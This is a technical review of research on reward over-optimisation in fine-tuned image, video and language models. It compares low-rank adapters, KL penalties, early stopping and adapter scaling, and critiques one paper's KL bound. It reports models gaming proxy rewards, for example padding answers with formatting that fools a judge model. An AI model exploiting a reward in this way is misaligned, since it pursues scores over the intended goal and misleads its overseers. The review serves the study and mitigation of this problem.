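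PickScore and HPSv2 take the prompt as input, so the highest-scoring image depends on the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor scores only the image, so the same picture is optimal for all 45 animal prompts, and it doesn't have to contain any of the animals. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw early signs of this when their images stopped matching the text beyond a certain aesthetic score. They ended training at the seventh epoch to avoid it.

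The lemma assumes the model can adopt any distribution, but a low-rank adapter cannot reach most of them, so the best distribution it can reach might keep some variety. Jena and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, training adapters with DRaFT-1 on 50,000 prompts, with either PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. They report severe collapse. For example, SDXL's pictures of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lost nearly all their variation in pose and background.

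Those experiments show that an adapter doesn't prevent collapse, but they don't show whether it reduces collapse. Jena and colleagues do not give the rank of their adapters, and neither they nor Clark and colleagues measured diversity in a fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

Clark and colleagues interpret collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. This is partly right, because a scorer that rates one image at a time cannot measure variety. But the lemma applies to any reward, so collapse alone is not evidence that the scorer rates individual images wrongly. Testing for that requires a second measure of quality.

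### Gains that other scorers do not share

Clark and colleagues provide such a measure by scoring models with HPSv2 after training them on different rewards. These are averages over four styles of prompt, from rank-32 runs:

| Method | Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | None | None | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-1 | PickScore | HPSv2 set | 0.2875 |
| DRaFT-LV | PickScore | HPSv2 set | 0.2870 |
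| DRaFT-1 | HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3332 |
| DRaFT-LV | HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.3349 |
| ReFL | HPSv2 | HPSv2 set | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-1 | HPSv2 | HPSv2 set | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | HPSv2 | HPSv2 set | 0.3536 |

These scores are on a scale of 0 to 1, so the base model's 0.2695 corresponds to the 27 given earlier. Training with DRaFT-LV raised the score by 0.084 when the reward was HPSv2 itself and by 0.0175, about a fifth as much, when the reward was PickScore. Changing the training prompts reduced the gain much less than changing the reward did.

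HPSv2 is a held-out reward for the PickScore models, and their scores on it rose. That suggests a real improvement, although both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model and may share the same flaws. Some of the other four-fifths of the gain from training on HPSv2 is probably error in the scorer that the adapter learned to exploit, but some may be a matter of taste. Clark and colleagues noticed that HPSv2 favours more colourful and less photorealistic pictures, which some people prefer.

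DRaFT-LV is the stronger optimiser, and it beat DRaFT-1 by 0.007 when both were trained on HPSv2. When both were trained on PickScore, its HPSv2 score was no higher than DRaFT-1's. Perhaps DRaFT-1 had already made all the gains that transfer from PickScore to HPSv2, though a difference as small as 0.007 could be noise.

Clark and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore. They describe models that overfit the reward and make high-scoring images of lower subjective quality. They compared scaling down the adapter with other remedies.

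Text alignment is another check, but the evidence on it conflicts. Jena and colleagues found that their reward-trained models consistently scored below the base model on CLIP's measure of how well an image fits its prompt, even though PickScore and HPSv2 both take the prompt into account. This was partly because prompts that asked for a photo often produced something closer to a cartoon. But Clark and colleagues found that their multi-reward model almost always generated "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time.

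Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested AlignProp with human raters, after training on HPSv2, and collected 500 responses on each question. The raters preferred the trained model's images to the base model's 79.2% of the time for quality and 65.6% for consistency with the text. So training an adapter on a learned reward can produce real gains before it does harm. These conflicting results probably depend more on how far training went than on the choice of scorer, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

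The difference between the score and the goal is easier to see with Clark and colleagues' simpler rewards. In one experiment, they rewarded images that are hard to compress. When pushed too far, the adapter filled the pictures with fine, high-contrast texture until they lost their meaning, and it gave an octopus more than eight arms.

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues prompted the model for one animal and rewarded it when an image classifier recognised a different one. When the prompt was for a mouse and the reward was for a cat, the model drew a mouse-shaped animal with cat-like texture. They wanted this result because they were studying the classifier's bias towards texture, but it also shows that a rank-8 adapter has enough capacity to exploit a scorer's weakness.

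### Adapters in video generation

An image scorer used to reward a video model cannot measure motion, because it scores only still frames. *InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a text-to-video model, ModelScopeT2V, with the image scorer HPSv2 as the reward. It used an adapter to save computation, but also to avoid forgetting and preserve the model's ability to produce smooth motion.

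To reduce the compute needed for training, they started from a real video with added noise rather than from pure noise. They ran only the last 12 of 20 denoising steps and passed the gradient back through the final step. The model learned to edit noisy videos into ones that HPSv2 scores highly, and after training it could still generate videos from text alone.

The adapter did not protect the motion. When Yuan and colleagues applied the reward densely across the frames, movement became less continuous. They switched to scoring one random frame from each quarter of the video, but shapes still twitched and colours jittered. They then gave less weight to frames further from the middle of the 16-frame clip:

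weight of frame i = exp(−λ|i − 8|)

With λ = 1, the middle frame has a weight of 1 and a frame four places away has a weight of about 0.02. This weighting made training stable. With λ = 0.5, which gives the outer frames more weight, the score dropped sharply and later recovered, but Yuan and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that the videos were getting worse.

The final model scored higher than the base model on HPSv2, with 0.2717 compared to 0.2506 on prompts about the training animals and 0.2682 compared to 0.2557 on prompts about other subjects. Two raters with experience in generative models preferred the final model's video quality in 75.5% of comparisons and the base model's in 9.0%.

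Yuan and colleagues stopped training that model at 20,000 steps because further training could make the videos look worse even as the reward kept rising. Its HPSv2 gain of 0.021 was only a quarter of DRaFT-LV's gain on images, so the good ratings are for a lightly optimised model and aren't evidence that the adapter would have kept quality high at a larger gain.

### Reinforcement learning of newer image models

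The experiments above date from 2023 and 2024 and rely on the scorer's gradient. Many researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning on flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which turn noise into an image by moving in a learned direction at each step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO to these models. It adds noise to each step of the sampler, which is normally deterministic, so that every step has a probability that training can raise or lower.

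Flow-GRPO trains a rank-32 adapter. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, training on rule-based rewards for placing the right objects or rendering the right words produced high scores but lowered image quality, and training on PickScore made the outputs lose their variety. A reward that supplies one number per image can therefore cause the same problems through an adapter as one that supplies a full gradient.

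With a suitable KL penalty, the model reached about the same reward while keeping its image quality, although training took longer. In language models, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

However, a KL penalty is hard to tune. In the DRaFT experiments of Jena and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave its best PickScore images with a penalty weight of 0.1 and broke down at higher weights, while SDXL did well at 10. Each weight they tried required a separate 32-GPU-hour training run.

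The penalty also holds back good changes along with bad ones, another drawback that He and colleagues designed GARDO to address. GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose scores seem unreliable, and it periodically updates the model that the penalty pulls towards. To address the separate problem of diversity collapse, it gives extra reward to high-quality images that differ from the rest.

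## Reinforcement learning of language models with low-rank adapters

Some researchers claim that an adapter already keeps a language model close to its starting point, so a developer can drop the KL penalty and save the compute needed to run the base model during training. This is a bolder claim than anyone has made for adapters in image generators. The Flow-GRPO experiments give a reason to doubt it, because image quality or variety suffered without the penalty even though the training used an adapter.

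### The claim that an adapter replaces the penalty

The claim began with Sun and colleagues, who used PPO to train LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. They took a supervised checkpoint and a reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for such experiments, and trained a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers for 100 steps. Each trained model answered 805 instructions, and a pool of language models, used in place of human judges, compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

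| Model | KL penalty | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised checkpoint | No PPO | 37.0 |
| Full fine-tuning (AlpacaFarm's own model) | Clamped | 46.7 |
| Rank-8 adapter | Standard | 46.7 |
| Rank-8 adapter | Clamped | 47.5 |
| Rank-8 adapter | None | 48.2 |

The standard penalty estimates the divergence at each token as log π(y) − log π₀(y), which can be negative. The clamped penalty replaces negative estimates with zero. Each adapter figure is an average over three runs, with a standard error of 0.2 points or less.

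Removing the penalty did no harm. Sun and colleagues thought this was because the frozen weights, which included all the feed-forward layers, had the same effect as the penalty. That explanation depends on which layers the adapter modifies, not on its rank, so it doesn't apply when adapters are on every layer, as Thinking Machines Lab later recommended.

The experiment also lacks a control. If full fine-tuning does equally well without the penalty, the adapter does not explain the result. Sun and colleagues call this comparison critical for verifying their hypothesis, but they could not run it because full fine-tuning needed eight GPUs and they had two. Gao and colleagues had already found that the penalty did no more than early stopping would, and no adapter was needed to explain that finding.

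### Divergence and over-optimisation at rank 8

Other measurements in the same paper count against the idea that the adapter kept the model close to its starting point. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew throughout training, and by step 180 it was about six times as large as with the standard penalty. If the adapter had been limiting the divergence as the penalty does, removing the penalty should have changed it much less.

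The win rate rose steeply as the divergence grew, peaked at about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, and then fell. Over a 200-token response, 0.12 nats per token adds up to roughly 24 nats, about five times the divergence in the earlier three-response example. A rank-8 adapter on the attention layers alone can evidently change a model's output distribution substantially.

The reward model's score rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence until that root passed 0.4, a divergence of 0.16 per token. So between about 0.12 and 0.16, the score was still rising while the win rate fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found. The thresholds are approximate because Sun and colleagues pooled runs with different penalties, and to reach the highest divergences they rewarded the model for moving away from its starting point. Even so, this looks like over-optimisation through a rank-8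 adapter, and Sun and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

### Factual accuracy

The paper's best evidence for a benefit comes from a held-out test of factual accuracy. Sun and colleagues asked each model for biographies of 183 people and scored them with FActScore, the share of a biography's individual claims that are correct.

| Model | Correct claims | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
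| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised checkpoint | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| Adapter with KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| Adapter with no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while the adapters lowered it by 0.3 and 1.3 points. Some of the difference may come from length. The fully fine-tuned model wrote about twice as much as the supervised checkpoint, and a longer text about an obscure person has to include facts the model has learned less well. The adapter trained without a penalty came closest to the fully fine-tuned model in length, and its share of correct claims was still 3.9 points higher.

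That adapter also had a slightly higher win rate than the fully fine-tuned model, so it hadn't kept its accuracy by learning less. This kind of comparison could show a better trade-off curve, but this one relies on a single fully fine-tuned checkpoint, which another group trained with its own settings and for fewer steps.

### Full fine-tuning without a penalty

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, ran the missing type of control on smaller models. They used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on the maths problems in GSM8K. The adapters covered every linear layer, with ranks of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. They trained every configuration with and without a KL penalty, using one random seed and 300 steps per run.

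Divergence from the base model grew with rank in all three models. It stayed small at ranks of 16 and below, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above. Accuracy changed little. Removing the penalty changed the average GSM8K score by −0.04 points for Qwen, +0.20 for Llama and +1.49 for Gemma, and saved an average of 7 to 20 minutes per run.

These results would suggest a better trade-off curve if the low-rank adapters had learned as much as the high-rank ones while drifting less. For Gemma, they may not have. Its GSM8K accuracy was:

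| Rank | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| 8 | 48.5% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| 64 | 51.0% | 48.1% |
| 128 | 52.3% | 46.4% |

Without the penalty, both accuracy and divergence rose with every increase in rank. Four points from a single seed can't establish a trend, but the obvious reading is that the smaller adapters drifted less partly because they had learned less. The results for Qwen and Llama are flatter. The tables omit the models' scores before training, so they don't show how much any of these runs learned.

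Rottman and colleagues then compared rank 16 with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B. The reward had one part for the right format and another for the right answer. These are the averages over the last 50 steps:

| Method | With penalty | Without penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0 |
| Rank-16 adapter | Just below 4.0 | Just below 4.0 |

The adapter runs also had about a tenth of the divergence of the full fine-tuning runs. Adding the penalty lowered divergence only slightly with either method. So in this set-up, using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning reduced divergence more than the penalty did, as Sun and colleagues had predicted.

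Two details weaken the comparison. Full fine-tuning did worse than the adapter even with the penalty, but both methods used the same learning rate, and Thinking Machines Lab found that they performed equally well once each had a suitable one. The penalty may also have been a weak baseline, since Rottman and colleagues used the default version in a popular training library and note that the way it enters the loss gives biased gradients.

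### The KL bound

Rottman and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a low rank should limit drift. They simplify the model to one layer with a frozen matrix W₀ and an update BA, and pass the layer's outputs through a sigmoid, which turns each one into a probability between 0 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent then trains B and A for t steps with learning rate η. If training changes A₀ to A₀ + ΔA and B₀ to B₀ + ΔB, the logits for an input x change by approximately

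Δz ≈ B₀ΔA x + ΔB A₀x

This leaves out the product of the two changes, which is small early in training. The proof bounds the KL divergence by first bounding the largest change in any logit, which gives

KL ≤ μ · exp(μ), where μ = √(rk) · (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖)

Here k is the number of inputs to the layer, and ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of a matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The factor √k is the typical length of x, whose entries they assume have variance 1. They describe the factor √r as the key structural insight because it makes the bound grow with rank.

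But the √r comes from an unnecessary step in the proof. To bound the length of ΔA x, the proof replaces ‖ΔA‖ with the Frobenius norm of ΔA (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which can be up to √r times as large. By the definition of ‖ΔA‖, the length of ΔA x is at most ‖ΔA‖ times the length of x, which is a tighter bound with no √r.

The second form of the bound replaces the norms with quantities that a developer would know:

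KL ≲ X · exp(X), where X = C(2√r + √d + √k)² and C = η√k · G · t · (1 + η√k · G)ᵗ

Here d is the number of outputs, and G is an upper bound on the size of the gradient at the logits. In the last lines of the proof, Rottman and colleagues replace the norms with their upper bounds and drop the factor √(rk), which appears in the first form, without explanation. The √r was never needed, but the √k should have stayed, so X should be 64 times as large for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

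The second form barely depends on rank. If d and k are both 4,096, then √d + √k is 128, and 2√r adds only 4 at rank 4 and 22.6 at rank 128. The square of the sum rises by 30%, from 17,424 to about 22,700. A bound of 0.10 at rank 4 would become about 0.13 at rank 128, while the measured divergence grew about tenfold.

The bound is also far too loose to limit anything in practice. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.000005 and 300 steps. The largest possible error for a sigmoid output is 1, so 1 is a natural value for G. With these numbers, X is about 1,840 at rank 4, even without the missing factor of 64. The theorem's upper bound on the divergence is then 1,840 × e^1,840.

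Rottman and colleagues also make the unusual assumption that every entry of A and B starts as a random number with variance 1, instead of setting B to zero. At rank 16, the entries of BA would have a standard deviation of 4, far larger than the weights in a typical language model. The theorem therefore measures drift from the base model with this random BA added, not from the base model itself.

Rottman and colleagues present the theorem as a heuristic that does not make quantitative predictions for real models. It doesn't make reliable qualitative predictions either, because an upper limit can rise with rank while the divergence stays the same. The measured growth is real but needs a different explanation. One possible explanation is that the larger adapters took larger effective steps, but this depends on the training multiplier, and the paper does not report α.

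### Reward collapse is not reward hacking

The most striking result in that study, that reward fell to zero under full fine-tuning, is evidence about stability rather than reward hacking. The model wasn't exploiting the proxy reward, because it had stopped producing either the right format or the right answers and so earned none.

An adapter that prevents this kind of breakdown is useful, but it doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. It might even make hacking more likely, because a run that breaks down at step 100 stops raising the proxy reward, while a stable run can continue long enough to find a flaw in that reward.

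GSM8K was also a poor test for reward hacking because its answer checker has few flaws to exploit. Accuracy tests on other problems show that the adapters did no obvious damage, but they can't show how the same adapters would behave with a reward that was easy to exploit.

### Sudden failure at high ranks

The sudden collapse above rank 64 that Kazakov and Javat found in Qwen3-8B may look like further support for low ranks. Their more recent experiments show that the threshold depends on the training set-up. They trained on the same 5,399 problems once with each batch size, so a larger batch meant fewer updates:

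| Rank | Batch of 64 (674 updates) | Batch of 128 (337 updates) | Batch of 256 (168 updates) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Rank 64 worked with the smallest batch and failed with the two larger ones. A second seed gave almost the same results for that rank, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Rank 256 still failed with more sampled answers per problem. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more, since every method, including full fine-tuning, failed at a batch size of 64 when the learning rate was constant.

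Kazakov and Javat wrote in an earlier abstract that high-rank adapters let the optimiser satisfy the reward through degenerate solutions that bypass reasoning, which would have made this a case of reward hacking. In the later version of the paper, they drop this explanation and attribute the result to optimisation instead.

The training curves fit the later account better. Tricking the answer checker would have raised the failed adapters' accuracy reward, but with the largest batches that reward hardly rose at any point.

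The adapters could also have exploited the format reward. Kazakov and Javat awarded up to 0.75 points for format, mainly for closing the reasoning section properly and then writing some answer, and 1 point for a correct answer. They kept the format reward smaller so that training would prioritize correctness, but a model that almost never finds the right answer can still collect the format points. Accuracy figures alone can't rule this out. Comparing the format rewards of the failed and successful runs would help settle it.

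Greater freedom to change the weights doesn't explain the failure, because full fine-tuning has the most freedom and still reached between 64% and 78% across three seeds with no KL penalty. This result conflicts with that of Rottman and colleagues, whose full fine-tuning run needed the penalty to train successfully. The two studies used different models, batch sizes, learning rates and schedules, so neither result is strong evidence about full fine-tuning in general.

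### Comparisons between types of adapter

In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared more than a dozen ways of training only a small part of a model. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an answer checker. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about 17,400 maths problems without a KL penalty, and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks.

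| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 40.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |
| Standard adapter, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| Standard adapter, rank 8 | 42.3% |
| Standard adapter, rank 16 | 43.9% |
| Standard adapter, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% |
| MiLoRA, rank 32 | 18.0% |
| PiSSA, rank 32 | 0.2% |

The rank-one adapter gained nothing over the base model. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum capacity, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that rank one was enough. Yin and colleagues' evidence for a minimum is weak. Their rank-32 adapter also scored 40.5% when they switched from their usual algorithm to plain GRPO, and they treat the differences between algorithms as insignificant. They tried no learning rate above 0.00001, which may have been too low for the smallest adapter.

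Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti also had trouble with low ranks in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*. Their rank-8 adapters consistently failed to learn the reasoning task in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained for less than a day on a single GPU. Kazakov and Javat got 78.1% at rank 8, but with a much larger model and four faster GPUs. A low rank may therefore hold back useful learning in short runs on small models, where any drop in reward hacking could simply come from the model learning less.

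DoRA, the best method in the table, separates the length of each column of weights from its direction and uses a low-rank update to change the direction. Kazakov and Javat also got good results with it and suggest that its structure makes it more stable than a standard adapter. However, they tested DoRA only up to rank 64, and a standard adapter also worked at that rank with the same batch size. Yin and colleagues found almost no difference with the 7-billion-parameter version of their model, where DoRA scored 55.0% and a standard adapter scored 54.8%.

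PiSSA and MiLoRA failed even though both use the same form of update as a standard adapter. They take their starting values from the frozen matrix, PiSSA from its strongest singular directions and MiLoRA from its weakest. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that both can do worse than a standard adapter when trained with verifiable rewards and can make training unstable. A low rank therefore does not guarantee stable training, since at the same rank of 32 one adapter improved the model and another ruined it.

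All these comparisons measure accuracy with a reward that is hard to cheat. They help show which adapters can learn, and a developer needs to know this before testing whether those adapters also learn exploits.

### Rewards that a language model can exploit

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show the effect of a weaker reward on the same maths problems. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, first with an answer checker and then with a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the problem, the correct answer and the response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5.

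With no penalty, the judge's scores for the 0.5-billion-parameter model rose sharply, while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to fill its answers with superfluous formatting that confused the judge. The same thing happened to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a worse result:

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy with answer checker | Accuracy with judge |
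| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The first two columns of results come from the same problems and starting model. Without a penalty, training with the checker nearly doubled accuracy, while training with the judge reduced it to almost zero. An experiment that uses only the checker, like the one by Rottman and colleagues, would not reveal the drop.

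Ackermann and colleagues propose a gradient penalty as a remedy for reward hacking. They argue that an exploit often sits on a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response greatly changes the score. Their method penalises large gradients, which steers training towards flatter regions where the proxy should be more accurate. Although it doesn't tie the model to its starting point, it protected accuracy better than the KL penalty did.

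This matters for adapters because the main argument for a low rank is that it limits drift. The KL penalty, which limits drift directly, prevented most of the damage in this experiment, and an adapter that limited drift as effectively might do the same. But the gradient penalty did better without limiting drift, so distance from the base model is at best a rough guide to how much hacking has occurred.

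Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on the AlpacaFarm instructions that Sun and colleagues used. Leaving out the KL penalty lowered the win rate by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, respectively. Sun and colleagues, who trained an adapter, found no loss from leaving it out. The adapter may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models, reward models and judges.

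Two studies give the most direct results on adapters themselves. In the rank-8 runs of Sun and colleagues, reward hacking took a milder form: the win rate fell while the reward model's score was still rising. It was severe in Gernitis's runs, where models with adapters of every rank padded their reasoning until they stopped giving answers.

Gernitis trained small models on maths with GRPO, as did Rottman and colleagues, but their results differed. With an answer checker as the reward, a rank-16 adapter stayed stable for 300 training steps without a penalty. With a reward that favoured extra reasoning steps, even a rank-one adapter with a penalty fell to zero accuracy within 80 training steps. The flaw in the reward probably mattered more than the rank. To measure the effect of rank separately, an experimenter could train adapters of several ranks against a judge like the one above and compare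 their true accuracy at equal judge scores.

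## Scaling the adapter down when sampling images

If an adapter has already learned an exploit, a developer can weaken the exploit without retraining by running the model with the adapter at less than full strength. Clark and colleagues found that this worked better on their image generator than stopping training early or adding a KL penalty. Scaling did less well in later tests, which measured diversity instead of held-out reward.

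### What the adapter scale changes

Running each layer on the weights W₀ + s(α/r)BA multiplies every singular value of the update by s. This changes the update's size but not its directions, rank or stable rank. Generating an image takes the same amount of compute at any scale, so a user can try many values with one trained adapter. Clark and colleagues suggest offering the scale to users as a control, like the guidance weight that already sets how strongly an image follows its prompt.

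The factor s applies once, to the product BA. If a script multiplies both B and A by s, the update is scaled by s², so an intended scale of 0.75 becomes about 0.56 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. Multiplying only one of the two matrices avoids this. Clark and colleagues describe multiplying "the LoRA weights" by a constant, which could mean scaling the product or scaling both matrices, so anyone copying those settings should check which one their own software does.

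The effect on a model's outputs isn't proportional to s. In the earlier example with three responses, the full update added 8 to the exploit's logit, so at scale s it adds 8s:

| Adapter scale | Exploit's probability | KL divergence from base model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 10.7% | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 46.8% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 4.9 |

Halving the scale nearly removes the exploit, while reducing it to 0.75 leaves the exploit in almost half of the responses. But this update only promotes the exploit. A real update also contains the improvements the developer wanted, and scaling shrinks those by the same factor.

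### Scaling as a penalty on distance

Jena and colleagues argue that a scaled adapter is what training would have produced if it had included a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let θ₀ be the base weights, θ* = θ₀ + Δ the fine-tuned weights, and f the training loss, which is the negative of the reward. They assume that training has reached a minimum of f and that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl:

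f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises in each direction. They then add a penalty with weight a:

a(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀)

At the minimum of the combined loss the gradient is zero, so

H(θ − θ*) + aH(θ − θ₀) = 0

The solution is θ = (θ* + aθ₀)/(1 + a), which equals θ₀ + Δ/(1 + a). This is the fine-tuned model with its update scaled by

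s = 1/(1 + a)

A scale of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a penalty weight of 1/3, and a scale of 0.5 to a weight of 1.

The algebra is correct, but reward fine-tuning rarely meets its assumptions. Developers often stop a run while the reward is still rising, as Prabhudesai et al. and Yuan et al. did to avoid spoiling their outputs. The loss may also have no minimum. In the three-response example, every increase in the exploit's logit makes the exploit slightly more probable, so no finite update gives the lowest possible loss.

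Jena and colleagues also assume that the loss is locally convex, meaning bowl-shaped near θ*. This is a mild assumption at a minimum of the loss, but the derivation also requires the same bowl to describe the loss all the way back to the base model, which may be far from θ*.

Another difficulty is that even if training finds the best update of rank r, the gradient of the loss over the full weights need not be zero, because changes that the low rank rules out could still lower the loss. Treating the entries of B and A as the weights θ would solve this problem, but multiplying θ by s would then multiply both matrices by s, which scales the update by s² instead of s.

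The lemma's description of the penalty is also wrong. The stated penalty is Tikhonov or L2 regularisation, which usually means the plain squared distance from θ₀, but the proof weights that distance by H. The result depends on this weighting, because H cancels only when it appears in both terms. With a plain squared distance, a direction with curvature h would keep a fraction h/(h + a) of its change, so the penalty would shrink changes less in directions with higher curvature.

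Weighting by H makes the penalty largest in the directions that most affect the proxy reward. Some of those directions may produce an exploit and others a real improvement, and the penalty does not distinguish between them.

### Which changes each remedy removes

A loss with two directions shows how scaling differs from the alternatives. Suppose that fine-tuning moves two weights, x and y, from 0 towards their best value of 1, and that the loss is

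f(x, y) = 5(x − 1)² + ½(y − 1)²

The curvature is 10 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. After time t, gradient descent with very small steps has moved x to 1 − e^(−10t) and y to 1 − e^(−t). When y reaches 0.5, x has reached 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999.

Adding the ordinary squared penalty (a/2)(x² + y²) moves the minimum to x = 10/(10 + a) and y = 1/(1 + a). With a = 1, y is again at 0.5 and x is at 0.909. Scaling a fully trained update by 0.5 puts both at 0.5.

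Which remedy is best depends on which direction carries the exploit. If it is the shallow direction, y, all three remedies halve the exploit, and early stopping keeps nearly all of the useful change in x. If it is the steep direction, x, early stopping has to happen much sooner to halve the exploit, and little of the useful change in y has happened by then:

| Remedy | Useful change kept when exploit is shallow | Useful change kept when exploit is steep |
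| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping | 99.9% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary squared penalty | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Scaling | 50% | 50% |

Each figure assumes that the remedy halves the exploit. Timing alone never makes scaling the best or worst remedy, because scaling always keeps the same share of both changes.

Useful changes often seem to come before reward hacking during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, and accuracy did the same in Gernitis's runs with the exploitable reward. If so, early stopping should usually work better than scaling the adapter down.

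The argument is weaker when training uses Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In this example, Adam would move x and y at about the same speed at first, so stopping early would give nearly the same result as scaling. Most of the image experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

The harm from an exploit may also grow faster with the size of the update than the benefit of the useful change does. Slightly stronger colours can improve a picture, while much stronger ones ruin it. If the benefit is proportional to the size of the update and the harm to its square, halving the update keeps half the benefit and only a quarter of the harm. Scaling the adapter down could then raise the held-out reward even though it shrinks every part of the update equally.

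### Held-out reward in the DRaFT experiments

Clark and colleagues compared the three remedies. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, using DRaFT-LV and their settings for large runs, and then scored the images with PickScore as an approximate measure of over-optimisation. For scaling, they ran the finished model with its adapter multiplied by constants below 1. For early stopping, they scored checkpoints from various points in the run. For the KL penalty, they trained several models, each with a different penalty weight.

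They found that scaling worked best at reducing overfitting to HPSv2, which was surprising because early stopping and KL penalties are the usual remedies for language models. This result, shown in a graph for one base model, one training reward and one held-out reward, is the main experimental support for scaling as a protection against reward hacking in the strict sense.

The KL penalty was probably weaker than it could have been. Clark and colleagues applied it only at the last of the 50 denoising steps, so it did not measure what the adapter changed at the other 49.

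In *Flow-GRPO*, a KL penalty protected image quality and kept the divergence small and nearly constant throughout training, so the poor result in the DRaFT comparison may be weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

The comparison with early stopping is fairer, since both remedies use the same run and need no extra training. The learning-rate schedule may still have favoured scaling. In their large runs, Clark and colleagues kept the rate constant for the first 100 steps, then lowered it in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number, to a tenth of its starting value by the end. At step 1,000 the rate was still about a third of its starting value, so a checkpoint from that point had missed the slower steps that let the weights settle. A short run with its own complete schedule would be a better test of early stopping.

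PickScore may also share some of HPSv2's flaws. If scaling removed only the flaws that PickScore can detect, the graph would still show an improvement.

For their showcase images, Clark and colleagues scaled the adapter of their multi-reward model to 0.75 to reduce overfitting. They show these images alongside ones from models trained on HPSv2 or PickScore alone, which they describe as overfit, with less diversity and photorealism. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling, because the multi-reward model was also trained on a different reward and for longer.

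### Diversity after scaling

Jena and colleagues tested adapter scaling on a different problem, the loss of diversity. They used four combinations of model (Stable Diffusion 1.4 or SDXL) and reward (PickScore or HPSv2). For each combination, they plotted trade-off curves for adapter scaling, KL penalties with eight weights from 0.1 to 50, and their own method, annealed importance guidance.

Their method runs the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side and mixes their estimates at every denoising step. If t counts down from T, where the image is pure noise, to 0, where it is finished, the mixed estimate is

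γ(t) × base estimate + (1 − γ(t)) × fine-tuned estimate

with γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

The fine-tuned model's weight rises from 0% at the start of sampling, when only the base model is used, to 100% at the end. With p = 2, the weight is 25% halfway through and 81% nine tenths of the way through. A larger p keeps the base model's weight high for longer. Jena and colleagues tried seven values of p, from 1 to 5.

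To measure reward, they generated images for more than 1,600 prompts from PartiPrompts and 3,200 from HPSv2. To measure diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the base model's images from the same starting noise. They used recall, their own measure of spread called spectral distance, and FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the average features of two sets of images and how those features vary.

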